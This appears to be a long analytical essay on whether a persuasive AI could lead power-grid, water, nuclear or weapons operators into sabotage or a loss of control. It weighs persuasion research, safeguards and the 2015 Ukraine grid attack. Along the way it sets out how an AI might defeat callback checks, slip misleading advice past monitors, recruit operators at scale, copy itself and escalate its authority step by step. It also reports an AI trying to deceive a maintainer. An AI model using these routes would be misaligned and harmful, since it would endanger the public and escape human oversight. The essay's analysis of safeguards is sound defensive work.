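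An AI could do the same for far more people. It could track what they all wanted, search through many more possible trades, and solve some of their problems itself. Each success would bring it more information and more people willing to deal with it. Binder therefore thinks that honest, rational persuasion sets a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be, and that this bound is likely to be well above human ability for a sufficiently intelligent AI.

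The logic of the lower bound is sound, since an AI that can use any method will do at least as well as one that sticks to the truth. How high the bound is depends on whether a good bargain exists, which will vary with the request. Binder supports the argument with one historical example and no measurements. The petition experiments count slightly against it, because giving people facts was no better than other approaches at getting them to sign. But signing a petition does little for the signer's own interests, so the experiments don't test the argument directly.

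### An operator asked to cause a blackout

Suppose an AI asks the operator from the earlier cost model to black out a city. She valued her loss from an accident at £500,000. If she values her loss from a blackout the same, and harm is now certain, she would need an offer worth more than £500,000. An AI with enough money could make that offer. The deal could benefit both the AI and the operator and still be a disaster, because the people who lose their power have no part in it.

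Such a deal would be very hard to make honestly, because no court would enforce it. Once the power was off, the AI would have no need to pay the saboteur, and if it paid first, she would have no need to act. Johnson's senators dealt with him for years and could see whether he kept his promises, but the saboteur would deal with the AI only once and couldn't hold it to account.

True evidence about how these deals turn out would also discourage her. Herbig calls espionage "a loser's game". Of the Americans who began spying since 1990, 68% received no payment and only 4% avoided prison. Some of the unpaid spies were caught before they delivered anything, and others had never wanted money. The figures leave out spies who were never caught, so the real odds are better. An honest adviser would still tell her to refuse, and a persuader who concealed the odds would be using deception instead of the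 rational persuasion that Binder describes.

For most operators, then, there is probably no honest bargain to be found, and Binder's lower bound is close to zero. The exceptions would be people with desperate debts or a deep grievance, and an AI that knew a great deal about many operators might be able to find them. Suppose that one operator in 500 would accept some offer that the AI could really make. The calculation used earlier for phishing emails then gives the chance of finding at least one such person:

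| Operators the AI could approach | Chance that at least one would accept |
|---|---|
| 10, at one plant | 2% |
| 3,000, at 300 plants | 99.8% |

If one operator in 500 would agree to do harm, an attacker who needed a particular plant would usually fail, but would almost certainly find someone if any plant would do. The one in 500 figure is invented, and no study provides a real one. At that rate, an AI that couldn't tell in advance who would accept would have to make about 500 offers for each success, and anyone who refused could raise the alarm.

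### An operator who thinks the AI would do better

Binder's argument is much stronger when the operator doesn't see the act as harmful. For example, an operator might have worked with an AI for three years and watched it spot faults her colleagues missed. The rules require a human to approve every change, but she has come to think they cause delays and put people in danger. She believes the public would be safer if the AI ran the plant by itself.

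The AI wouldn't have to pay the operator or make anything up. She already thinks it makes fewer mistakes than the people on her shift, and she might be right. It could point to its real record and would only have to persuade her to act on that view. Like Lemoine, she could break her employer's rules believing she was doing the right thing.

She could still be badly wrong, because the record she relies on comes from a period when people could overrule the AI. That record is good evidence that the AI understands the plant, but much weaker evidence of how the AI would behave once nobody could stop it. An AI that meant to misuse its control later would have strong reason to give excellent advice while people could still overrule it.

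If the case for handing over control is as strong as the operator thinks, she can take it to her managers and the regulator, who can test it and add safeguards. An AI that offered a fair bargain would lose little by letting her do so. If the AI presses her to act before anyone else finds out, she should be suspicious, however good its advice has been.

Binder thinks the combined result could be bad even if every operator judged her own plant correctly. Suppose each of 100 operators would gain a benefit worth £1,000 by handing over her plant. Each handover also makes the AI more powerful, which costs all 100 operators £50 each.

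One operator's gain from her own decision: £1,000 − £50 = £950

Each operator's result if all 100 agree: £1,000 − (100 × £50) = −£4,000

Each of them is £950 better off agreeing, whatever the others do, but together they end up £4,000 worse off than if everyone had refused. To solve this, they would need a rule that bound them all. Better information wouldn't help, because none of them is mistaken about her own interests.

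Competition might help somewhat. Binder suggests rival AIs could offer better terms and settle for less influence in return, and people might have their own AI to examine the offers. But he doubts the competition would stay even, since an AI that was slightly better at finding trades could use what it gained to extend its lead.

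## What a persuaded operator could hand over

Few real operators could hand over a plant by themselves, though Binder's example assumed that each operator could. Colleagues, the employer's rules and the equipment itself limit the damage an operator can do from her own desk. Usually managers, and sometimes regulators, decide whether to give an AI lasting authority to run a plant.

### A grid control room

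An operator in a grid control room watches the flow of power across a region and can open circuit breakers remotely, which disconnects whatever is beyond them. Depending on her job, she may also tell power stations to change their output or decide whether a company can take a line out of service for repairs.

Control software can limit each operator to one area. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training organisation SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, gives the example of one workstation that can open only the eastern breakers and another that can open only the western ones. Someone who persuaded the eastern operator could not use her workstation to black out the west. The report also suggests software that asks the operator to confirm a command. This would catch slips, but an operator who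 has already decided to open a breaker will confirm the command, so stopping her would require confirmation from somebody else.

Other checks apply to spoken instructions. The US federal energy regulator approved standards that require three-part communication for operating instructions on the grid (FERC, 2015). The first person gives an instruction, the second repeats it, and the first confirms that the repetition is right or gives the instruction again. The repetition doesn't have to be word for word, according to a draft from NERC, the body that writes the standards (*COM-002-4 Operating Personnel Communications Protocols*, 2014).

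Three-part communication prevents misunderstandings, but it does little to prevent deception, because an impostor would confirm that the operator heard a false instruction correctly. Snohomish PUD's *Communications*, the rules of one American utility, also requires staff to identify themselves and make sure they know who they are talking to when they give or take switching orders.

The operator can also confirm the instruction through a second channel, for example by hanging up and calling the supposed sender on a number from the company's directory. An AI might imitate a colleague's voice, but it would also have to intercept the new call to pass this check.

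### The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016), an alert from ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems, says the attacks on the three companies began within 30 minutes of each other. The attackers opened the breakers remotely, using what the companies believed were stolen but genuine login details.

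SANS and E-ISAC report that the attackers first used emails to trick office staff into opening infected documents, and that they seem to have got in more than six months before the blackout. ICS-CERT was less certain that the infected documents had provided the stolen logins. On the day, the attackers took over the operators' workstations, locked the operators out, and disconnected at least 27 substations without persuading any operator to cut the power.

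The attackers also tried to slow the recovery by wiping computers and disabling the devices that passed commands to the substations. Staff still restored power within hours by working manually. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that the staff essentially disconnected the infected computers from the grid. Two months later, the companies were still operating under constraints.

ICS-CERT based its account on interviews at six Ukrainian organisations and could not check the technical evidence. But SANS staff had seen some of that evidence, and SANS and E-ISAC rated the claim that a cyberattack caused the blackouts as confirmed. They also rated the impact on Ukraine's power system as low, because the outage was short and affected only a small share of the country's customers.

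The attack shows that someone who wants to cause a blackout may not need an operator's agreement. An AI that was skilled at hacking could try the same approach, and might find it easier than persuading a trained person to do something she knows is harmful. But one case can't show which is easier, because the attackers may never have considered persuasion, or may have thought it too likely to expose them.

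The operators could not stop an intruder who had taken over their screens, but they stayed loyal and used their knowledge of the grid to help restore it. If only one operator were persuaded, her colleagues would similarly be free to undo what she had done, unless she had damaged equipment they needed.

ICS-CERT advised companies to limit remote access as far as possible. If outsiders only need to monitor a system, hardware should prevent them from controlling it, because an intruder might change a software setting. Companies should also practise running or shutting down their equipment safely as if the control system were actively interfering. The agency was thinking of human attackers, but the same preparation would help if an AI misused its access.

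### Water and nuclear plants

An operator at a water plant can typically start and stop pumps, open valves and change how much of a chemical goes into the water. The size of the dosing equipment limits how much she can add. Alarms and routine samples may reveal a mistake, and treated water often sits in storage before it reaches anyone's tap, which gives colleagues time to act.

Nuclear plants rely more on automatic protection. If a measurement such as pressure or temperature passes a set limit, the protection system shuts the reactor down without waiting for an operator. The system follows fixed rules, so persuasion doesn't work on it. But the fuel still produces heat after a shutdown, so the plant has to keep cooling it.

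But people sometimes have to take automatic systems out of service to test or repair them. A persuader might therefore do better to target someone who approves maintenance than the operator at the controls. Plants usually require several people to review work on important safety equipment, but the reviewers may all rely on the same analysis.

AI may soon help produce that analysis. According to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026), the US Energy Department is seeking AI agents that can automate safety analyses and continuously write work plans. The proposal includes strict access controls, tests of the AI's output and complete logs. An error in such a plan could weaken a safety system even if everyone followed the procedure.

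A blackout starts at once, but staff can often reverse it by closing breakers. Contaminating a water supply or damaging a reactor would usually take longer, leaving more chances to prevent it, but the harm would be much harder to undo.

### Nuclear weapons command

Nuclear forces are the best-known users of the two-person rule. In the United States, for example, the two officers of a missile launch crew must check that their order is genuine and then act together, so persuading one of them is not enough to launch a missile.

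The rule doesn't restrain the leader who gives the order. The US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) notes that in China only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has this authority. Officers can still refuse a manifestly unlawful order, but they mainly check whether the order is authentic, and an order from a misled president would pass that check.

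There are formal limits on delegating nuclear decisions to AI. A US defence law for 2025 calls for a person to take part in these decisions. In late 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that leaders would keep nuclear decisions for themselves even without such limits, because politicians are very confident in their own judgement and authoritarian rulers are especially unwilling to share power. Militaries also have less use for AI in nuclear war than in conventional war, because most nuclear targets are large and chosen in advance. The commentary cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which was for nuclear decisions.

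This is a good argument that leaders won't formally hand over the decision. It is weaker evidence that they would resist bad advice, since a law requiring a human decision doesn't control what that person reads beforehand. AI Frontiers itself reports that AI-generated images have misled heads of state. It also warns that new missiles could cut the time to decide on a response from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. A leader might then have to act before anyone could independently confirm a warning.

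### How the safeguards change the odds

An invented example shows how much these safeguards could matter. Suppose 200 operators can each cause serious harm alone, and an AI approaches them one after another. Each approach has a 1% chance of success, and the results are independent, meaning that one operator's answer tells you nothing about the next one's. The chance that at least one operator agrees is

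1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 87%

Now suppose a two-person rule divides the operators into 100 pairs, and both members of a pair have to agree. If they decide independently, the chance for one pair is 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. The chance of success with at least one of the 100 pairs is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰ = 1%

But partners might not decide independently. If the second agrees half the time once the first has agreed, each pair has a 0.5% chance of agreeing:

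1 − (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰ = 39%

Operators can also report an approach. Go back to the 200 who can act alone, and suppose each refusal has a 10% chance of leading to a report, which ends the whole attempt. An approach can then succeed (1%), fail and lead to a report (9.9%), or fail without one (89.1%). In the last case the AI tries the next operator, so only the first two outcomes decide the result. The chance that a success comes first is

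1 ÷ (1 + 9.9) = 9%

The same method gives the results for pairs when members who refuse may also report the AI.

| Who has to agree | Nobody reports | Each refusal has a 10% chance of ending the attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One operator | 87% | 9% |
| Two, deciding independently | 1% | 0.1% |
| Two, where the second agrees half the time once the first has | 39% | 5% |

The 1% chance of success per approach is the most important assumption, and no study provides a measured figure. If it were 0.1%, the chance of persuading at least one of 200 operators would fall from 87% to 18%, or to 1% with reporting. If it were one in 100,000, the upper end of Taylor and Snow's estimate for treason, the chance of persuading at least one would be 0.2% even without reporting.

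The 87% also assumes that the approaches are independent. Suppose instead that the AI has a single trick, with a 1% chance of working on everyone and a 99% chance of working on nobody, perhaps because the operators all follow the same procedure. The chance of success is then 1% whether the AI tries it on one person or 200. Real approaches are probably partly independent, because operators share training and procedures but differ in their debts, grievances and loyalties.

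A two-person rule works much better if the second person checks the evidence herself than if she trusts her partner or reads the same false report. Partners who consult different instruments would be harder to deceive together. The 50% figure is invented too, but it isn't far-fetched, since half of the hospital teams in the simulated emergency followed a senior doctor's wrong order.

The 10% reporting rate may be too high. Staff at the university in the phishing study reported only 5.6% of the simulated emails, and at that rate the AI's chance of succeeding before anyone reports it would rise to 15%. Operators might be more likely to report a request to harm a plant than an ordinary suspicious email, but only if they recognised that the request would cause harm.

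The assumption that one report ends everything is more doubtful. Suppose the 200 operators work for 20 companies with ten operators each, and a report protects only the company that receives it. The AI then has about a 6% chance at each company, and the chance of success at one or more of the 20 is

1 − (1 − 0.063)²⁰ = 73%

If companies shared reports with each other, it would fall back to 9%. SANS and E-ISAC likewise concluded from the Ukrainian attack that sharing information is key to recognising and responding to a coordinated attack.

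A human recruiter might approach operators one at a time, but an AI could contact all 200 at once, before anyone had reported it. Reports would help only if they arrived before a persuaded operator acted. A required delay before dangerous actions would give the reports time to arrive, but it would also slow operators down in a real emergency.

Finally, in the example, every successful persuasion counts as harm. In practice, an operator who agrees might lack access, an automatic system might block the action, or her colleagues might reverse it within minutes.

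### AI tools already in control rooms

Managers can also give an AI access without anyone being tricked or breaking a rule. By 2026, grid companies were doing this, mostly for tools that analyse information and advise staff.

California's grid operator, CAISO, uses a system called Genie to review outage requests, in which companies ask to take power stations or lines out of service. Khuhro says in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that CAISO receives more than 700 new requests a day from much of the western United States, and that reviewing them took about 40 hours of staff time. Each night, Genie now analyses more than 500 of the next day's requests in under eight minutes and marks the unusual ones. Other parts of the system answer questions about procedures or monitor for new risks. Human reviewers see the evidence and make the final decisions. Khuhro is an executive at OATI,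 which built Genie, so he has an interest in presenting it well.

CAISO introduced the system gradually. According to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*, OATI first spent several months consulting more than 200 staff. It then created artificial test cases, and grid operators tested each of the four AI agents separately. The project was still a pilot when CAISO's chief executive described it in *California ISO 2025 year in review* (Mainzer, 2025).

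Even in a system like this, it matters how carefully people check the results. Khuhro's figures imply that staff used to spend about three and a half minutes on each request. If they now spend much less, they may also be spending less time looking for problems. When people at an industry panel asked how to catch critical things the AI misses, part of the answer was to have a human as a second check, but automation bias makes that check less reliable.

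Other projects are closer to the decisions operators make in real time. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes how machine learning can give operators recommendations at critical moments. PNNL, a US government laboratory, hopes AI models can support staff who may have as little as three hours to make important decisions (PNNL, 2026).

Argonne National Laboratory's *GridMind* describes an AI "co-pilot" that discusses a grid problem with an operator in plain language and explains its recommendations. The researchers tested it on standard models of power grids, not in a working control room. Established engineering software produces all the numbers, which should prevent the AI from inventing them. An assistant could still mislead an operator by giving correct numbers but omitting an important one.

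Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that uneven or unauditable results are holding back utilities' wider use of AI. One expert said most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards what information an AI had used, what it had done or why.

### Official guidance on human oversight

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, led by CISA in the United States and ASD's ACSC in Australia, published joint advice on using AI with the computers that run physical equipment. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* says that large language models, the kind behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The agencies see a place for them mainly in business offices, while simpler predictive models help detect equipment faults.

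The agencies want people to take part in critical decisions and to be able to return to manual control or ordinary automation. They prefer systems that send data out to the AI without giving it permanent access to the control network. They also recommend logging the AI's actions under its own identity, so investigators can tell them apart from an employee's.

Keeping the AI out of the control network stops it from opening a breaker itself, but the AI could still advise an operator to open one. Human approval can catch the AI's mistakes, but it also makes the person who approves worth persuading. The agencies therefore advise training staff to check the AI against evidence it didn't supply, such as a separate sensor or their own senses. For example, an operator can touch a pump to feel whether it is vibrating.

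The agencies also warn that people who depend on AI may lose the skills to run equipment without it. This would weaken the defence that worked in Ukraine. A company may still have manual controls but no employees left who have used them.

The guidance is advice, so its effect depends on whether companies follow it. The day after it came out, WaterISAC passed it on to water utilities in *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025). Regulators and auditors can apply more pressure. According to a headline in Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, New York has audited utilities' use of AI and found a risk in their "growing dependency" on it.

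### Are managers and regulators likelier targets?

Managers and regulators can hand over more than an operator can. A persuaded operator might take one harmful action for an AI or give it a few hours of access before somebody noticed. A manager can approve a tool for every control room in the company and keep it there for years, and a regulator can change what all the companies in a region may do.

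A manager also has fewer reasons to refuse. Approving new technology is part of her job, so she doesn't have to betray anyone, and the AI can offer her a real benefit, such as saving hours of staff time each day. In terms of the earlier cost model, she sees a large gain and a small chance of harm, and may be right about both. If something goes wrong, she will share the blame with the experts and committees who advised her.

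The operator might never face one big decision about handing over control. A company could let an AI summarise alarms, then recommend responses, then carry out the routine ones, with good results at each stage. A persuader would only have to argue for the next small step. Some steps may not be hers to decide. The agencies note that some equipment now arrives with AI built in, and Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a supplier's update can change how an AI tool behaves without going through the utility's process for approving changes.

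However, managers and regulators rarely decide alone or in a hurry. The agencies recommend involving senior leaders, engineers and security staff in decisions about AI, and CAISO took months to test Genie. A persuader would have to convince many people, including some whose job is to find faults, and would leave a written record for auditors. An operator on a night shift could act within minutes, before anyone could object. Managers can also withdraw an approval, which isn't possible with a chemical once people have drunk it.

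Rising demand for power, staff shortages and suppliers' sales teams already give managers reasons to adopt these tools, so an AI may not need to persuade them. If managers later give an AI too much authority, it may be hard to tell whether the AI's own arguments made any difference.

Whom a persuader targets probably depends on what the persuader wants. An operator is more useful to someone who wants an immediate blackout, although the Ukrainian attackers caused one without an operator's help. An AI that wanted lasting control would gain much more from persuading managers and regulators, and could do so by working well and letting them draw their own conclusions. The best protection against that is to test what the AI does when it has the chance to misuse its access, and to keep enough trained staff to run the plant without the AI.

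## The argument from the experiments to a loss of control

A persuaded operator could do serious harm without causing a loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. A blackout that staff reverse the same evening would not meet this definition, even if it hurt many people.

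The argument that AI could bring this about by talking to operators has five premises:

1. AI out-persuades skilled humans in conversation.
2. This ability carries over from opinions to costly, forbidden acts.
3. It carries over from the public to trained operators.
4. An AI could reach such people often enough without anyone stopping it.
5. Their compliance would be enough to transfer control.

The argument also assumes that an AI would try, either for a goal of its own or because someone told it to. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a separate condition, alongside ability and opportunity. In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to deceive a software maintainer although nobody had told it to, which makes the assumption hard to dismiss.

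Below, evidence for a premise is direct if researchers have measured what the premise describes, and indirect if they have measured something similar.

### Beating skilled humans in conversation

The evidence here is direct, and it is strong for typed conversation. AI changed more opinions than champion debaters and raised more money than professional canvassers. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how much each of 275 debaters and online workers changed participants' opinions. The most persuasive, a debater who had practised against the AI, moved participants by 9.9 points, four points less than the AI's average. The AI was more persuasive than the humans on all ten policy issues.

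However, the conversations were between strangers, and the AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human speed and message length. Hackenburg and colleagues also say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

Even a large lead over human persuaders doesn't show that an AI would succeed with an operator. Suppose a skilled human could talk one operator in 10,000 into sabotage. An AI three times as effective, roughly its margin over the canvassers, would succeed with three in 10,000. The experiments compare AI with people, but the danger also depends on how often people can talk operators into sabotage, which nobody knows.

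### From opinions to costly, forbidden acts

In experiments, AI conversations got people to sign petitions and give to charity, and chatbots talked investors into choosing the worse of two funds. Nobody had to break a rule or risk more than a few pounds. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures, so success at changing opinions does not reliably predict success at getting people to take even a small action.

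There is no evidence on whether AI can persuade people to do something they know is harmful, forbidden and against their own interests. The AI-box games come close, because some gatekeepers knowingly released a supposed AI, but a human played the AI and the release harmed nobody. Bengio and colleagues point out that being wrong has worse consequences for people in the real world than in an experiment, which is a reason to expect smaller effects there.

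Linch describes a kind of persuasion that could lead to a very harmful act without changing anyone's values. A persuader can change what people expect others to do, and people acting on that expectation can make it true. Linch's example is convincing each general that all the others support a coup. A general who would be shot for joining a failed coup and sidelined for opposing a successful one may dislike the plan but still join once he believes that everyone else has.

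This is a better reason to worry about governments and armies than about control rooms. Causing a blackout is still dangerous and illegal for an operator even if someone at another plant has caused one too, and she can ask the colleagues on her shift what they intend to do. This reason might matter more in control rooms if an AI already seemed to be in charge and each operator thought resisting alone would be pointless.

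### From the public to trained operators

The evidence on trained people is indirect and mixed. Wrong AI advice misled doctors and consultants, and a stranger on the telephone got 21 of 22 nurses to start giving an overdose. But West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as members of the public. None of these people thought they were doing harm. The studies therefore support the claim that an AI could deceive or mislead an operator, but not that it could persuade her to commit sabotage.

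An operator would start out opposed to sabotage, but opposition alone may not protect her much against an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the AI was more persuasive than humans by 8.7 points among participants who were relatively hostile to a policy, and by 3.7 points among those who were relatively favourable. This may be partly because people who already agree have less room to move. The participants had also volunteered to discuss politics, and the researchers warn that people who would never volunteer may respond differently.

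Bengio and colleagues summarise another experiment that more closely resembles an assistant misleading someone at work. An AI that was trying to cause errors raised people's error rate by 40 percentage points within half an hour. The 108 participants had $30 incentives and worked on realistic scenarios with 40,000-word documents, which would be hard to check in that time. No human tried to cause the same errors, so the result doesn't show whether the AI was better at this than a person would have been.

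Colleagues may not be an independent check either. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical case in which an AI tells a politician that a trusted adviser is disloyal. The AI is also behind a think tank report and many letters that seem to support the claim. An operator who asks a colleague for a second opinion could have the same problem if the colleague has just consulted the same assistant. However, she can often check a gauge or a pump herself, which is much easier than checking an adviser's loyalty.

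*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports a survey of eight researchers, conducted for FAR.AI, a safety research organisation. The researchers disagreed widely about how effective AI would be at persuading people inside an organisation.

### Reaching operators without anyone stopping it

An AI that a company has already installed can reach an operator without having to get past anyone. Grid companies are putting AI tools in control rooms, and armed forces are adopting them too. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* cites US defence secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 announcement that the chatbot Grok would operate alongside Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network.

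An installed assistant is also easier to watch than a stranger, because the company can record everything the assistant tells staff. Bengio and colleagues warn that monitoring for manipulation is difficult, partly because researchers disagree about what counts. A monitor would probably notice an assistant asking someone to black out a city, but it might well miss a fault summary that was accurate in every statement and omitted the fact that mattered. Monitoring therefore seems more useful against open requests for sabotage than against misleading advice.

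An AI contacting operators from outside would have to get past identity checks and would risk being reported each time it failed. In the invented example of 200 operators, giving each refusal a 10% chance of being reported cut the AI's chance of success from 87% to 9%. The real reporting rate is unknown. The evidence for this premise is indirect, and it is stronger for an AI that gives advice every day than for one the operators don't know.

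### Whether compliance would transfer control

A persuaded operator can give an AI only the access she has. Bengio and colleagues say that the danger depends on how critical the system is, what the AI can reach and what it has permission to do. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, staff restored power within hours even though the attackers had taken over the operators' workstations. This is only one case, and the attackers were people, but it shows that someone can take over the workstations without gaining lasting control of the grid.

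In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor list engineering measures that would limit the damage from a badly behaved AI. Under "least privilege", each person or program gets only the access it needs. A fail-safe puts equipment into a safe state when something goes wrong, and designers can make actions reversible. These measures would work just as well if an operator had given the AI its access. The essay leaves out military AI, so it offers less reassurance about weapons.

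Brief access might lead to lasting access. An AI could use a few hours on a network to copy itself elsewhere or give itself new permissions, or it could persuade a manager who can approve its use for years. But persuasion would then be only one of the abilities it needed. Bengio and colleagues list seven that bear on loss of control, including deception, planning, evading oversight and self-copying, and think an AI would have to combine several of them over a long period. No experiment or known incident shows persuasion leading to a lasting loss of control over infrastructure.

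Bengio and colleagues also describe a passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop making the important decisions themselves. That could happen without an AI persuading any operator to break a rule.

### Putting the premises together

The conclusion follows only if all five premises are true, and five likely premises can add up to an unlikely conclusion. Suppose each has a 70% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are. The chance that all five are true is

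0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 17%

At 90% each, it would be 59%. The 70% and 90% are invented, and this kind of calculation can easily make a danger look too small. An AI that could talk ordinary people into serious crimes would probably do fairly well with operators too, so accepting the premise about forbidden acts should raise confidence in the premise about operators.

The calculation also covers only one route to the conclusion. An AI could instead deceive the operator about what an action does. She would then see the act as neither costly nor forbidden, so the argument would need a premise about deception in place of the one about such acts. The studies of nurses, phishing and faulty advice give that new premise some indirect support. The argument would still depend on the premise that compliance would transfer control, for which there is no evidence.

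An argument about deception depends little on the experiments on opinions, however. Someone could believe that AI is no better than a canvasser at changing people's politics and still worry that it will mislead an operator about a valve. People who infer the danger from the political experiments may be partly right about the danger, but the experiments are poor evidence for it.

### The case that AI will become far more persuasive

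The premises so far concern AI as it was in 2026. In an essay for Forethought, Linch argues that AI could soon go well beyond the best human persuaders, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face politics and Zhou Enlai, China's first premier, in diplomacy.

Linch thinks this ability would be central to the earliest routes to an AI takeover. One reason to think so is that, until robots could build and repair things without human help, an early AI would need people to run power stations and approve its requests, so the ability to win their cooperation would be especially valuable. Linch also thinks that very persuasive AI could be disastrous without a takeover, for example by leading people to believe false things when they most needed good judgement.

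Some features of AI development suggest that AI will become more persuasive. Bengio and colleagues report that training a model on whether it convinced people can make it more persuasive. Ordinary training may do this by accident. In one experiment they cite, training on human feedback made an AI better at convincing people that its answers were right, but no better at giving right answers. AI agents can also research a target, send presents or make threats, which a chatbot in an experiment can't do.

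Experiments may also understate what models can already do. In the October essay, Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o. When OpenAI had contractors rate the model's written arguments, it scored at about the 78th percentile of human writers. In the covert experiment on Reddit, where the AI accounts lied about who they were, they ranked at about the 98th. The tests measured different things, and the Reddit figures probably overstate the AI's advantage, so lying may explain little of the gap. But a hostile AI wouldn't have to follow an ethics committee's rules, and tests that follow them could underestimate how persuasive it would be.

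Larger models alone would probably not produce a superhuman persuader soon. The British experiments associated each tenfold increase in computing power with about 1.6 extra points of persuasion, or 1.8 in the figure that Bengio and colleagues cite. The average effect was 9.4 points. At 1.8 points per tenfold increase, doubling it would take

9.4 ÷ 1.8 = 5.2 tenfold increases

or about 170,000 times as much computing power. Changes in how developers refine a model can matter more, as the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o suggests. The trend also comes from single conversations about politics and can't show how good AI might become at building a relationship over years.

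In a note added to the December essay after new reports that AI was speeding up AI research, Linch writes that superhuman persuasion now seems somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can do that research entirely by itself. If fully automated research comes first, an AI might have other ways of gaining power by the time it becomes a superhuman persuader. The older essay *Risks from AI persuasion* treats persuasion as a smaller threat, perhaps a tenth as large as that from more standard failures to make AI pursue the right goals, but says countermeasures could still be worthwhile.

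### A small advantage, used patiently on many people

An AI might not need to be much better than a human persuader. It could run many copies of itself, approach thousands of people and concentrate on the few who responded. It could also wait for a crisis. Lenin failed for years to bring about a revolution before the First World War gave him an opportunity. An AI that supported many ambitious people at once would need only one of them to be well placed when a crisis came.

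The invented figures below show why numbers could matter more than skill.

| Persuader | People approached in a year | Success rate | Expected recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled human | 100 | 0.10% | 0.1 |
| AI ten times as persuasive, with the same reach | 100 | 1.00% | 1 |
| AI no more persuasive, with far greater reach | 100,000 | 0.10% | 100 |
| AI a fifth more persuasive, with far greater reach | 100,000 | 0.12% | 120 |

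Greater reach also means more refusals. The AI in the last row would recruit 120 people and fail to recruit 99,880. If people reported it at the same rate as university staff reported phishing emails (5.6%), there would be about 47 reports for every recruit. No plant has 100,000 operators, so the strategy suits someone who wants supporters anywhere in society much better than someone who wants to control one reactor.

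An AI could avoid most of those reports by influencing people slowly and never asking for anything alarming. The evidence so far doesn't suggest that this works well. Eight weeks of covert arguments from a chatbot barely changed its users' politics, and the effect of a single open conversation had mostly faded after several months. Hackenburg and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or add to it.

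### Whether persuasion has a ceiling

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think this because, in their view, the outcome of persuasion depends so much on chance that extra skill hardly helps, and skilled humans are already close to the limit. In chess, computers had much more room to outdo people, because people can't calculate fast enough.

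Natural selection has probably made people both better at persuading and harder to fool, but nothing comparable happened with advanced mathematics, so it would be less surprising for AI to overtake the best mathematicians than the best persuaders. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier and others add that people look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or doesn't have their interests at heart, which may be why propaganda and advertising usually change few minds.

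*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that people are bad at judging where such limits are. In 1968, the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and won. But in 1997 a computer beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The essay also says that human methods for predicting the shapes of proteins had stalled at about 40% accuracy, but this was not the limit of what was possible, because an AI system, AlphaFold, then reached about 90%.

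These examples show that a human plateau is weak evidence of a ceiling, but they may not be a good guide to persuasion. A chess program can play millions of games and gets each result quickly. An AI can practise changing survey answers in much the same way, because the result arrives within minutes. It would get almost no practice at talking operators into sabotage, since attempts would be rare and risky. Progress may therefore be much faster on the tasks researchers can measure than on getting operators to do harm.

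Even if there is a limit to how skilled AI can become at persuasion, it could have other advantages over people. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it is unclear how far their prediction should allow for minor human limitations, such as limited patience when persuading someone. An AI that was no more skilled than a good human persuader but never ran out of patience could fit their prediction and still be dangerous.

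The natural suspicion that Mercier describes might not help much against an assistant. People judge a source partly by its record, so an operator may trust an assistant that has given good advice for years. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* accepts that persuasion has a limit, and doubts that AI could convince people that 1 + 1 = 3. But it argues that an AI could get most people to do something slightly crazy, and that this would be enough. The two sides may therefore agree that there is a limit but disagree about how much harm an AI could do within it.

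### Volume, speed and scale

If the AI's lead in the experiments came from volume and speed, faster AI may not increase that lead much. Across 13 groups of conversations in the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups. The AI already sent 294 words in under a second, and reading them takes more than a minute at a typical speed of 240 words a minute. A faster reply would therefore not help, and people might not finish a longer one. To become much more persuasive, an AI would need better claims or some other source of influence.

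Researchers did not assign the number of claims at random, so that number may partly reflect other differences between the groups. Still, the finding suggests that a persuader with superhuman speed does not need a superhuman understanding of people.

In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna argues that some worries about persuasive AI are overblown and that the main danger lies in who controls it. A few powerful actors could dominate what the paper calls the "marketplace of arguments", the stock of arguments that people draw on when they discuss moral and political questions. This could happen even if AI were no more persuasive than a human. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar concern about developers, who could influence many contests at once by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

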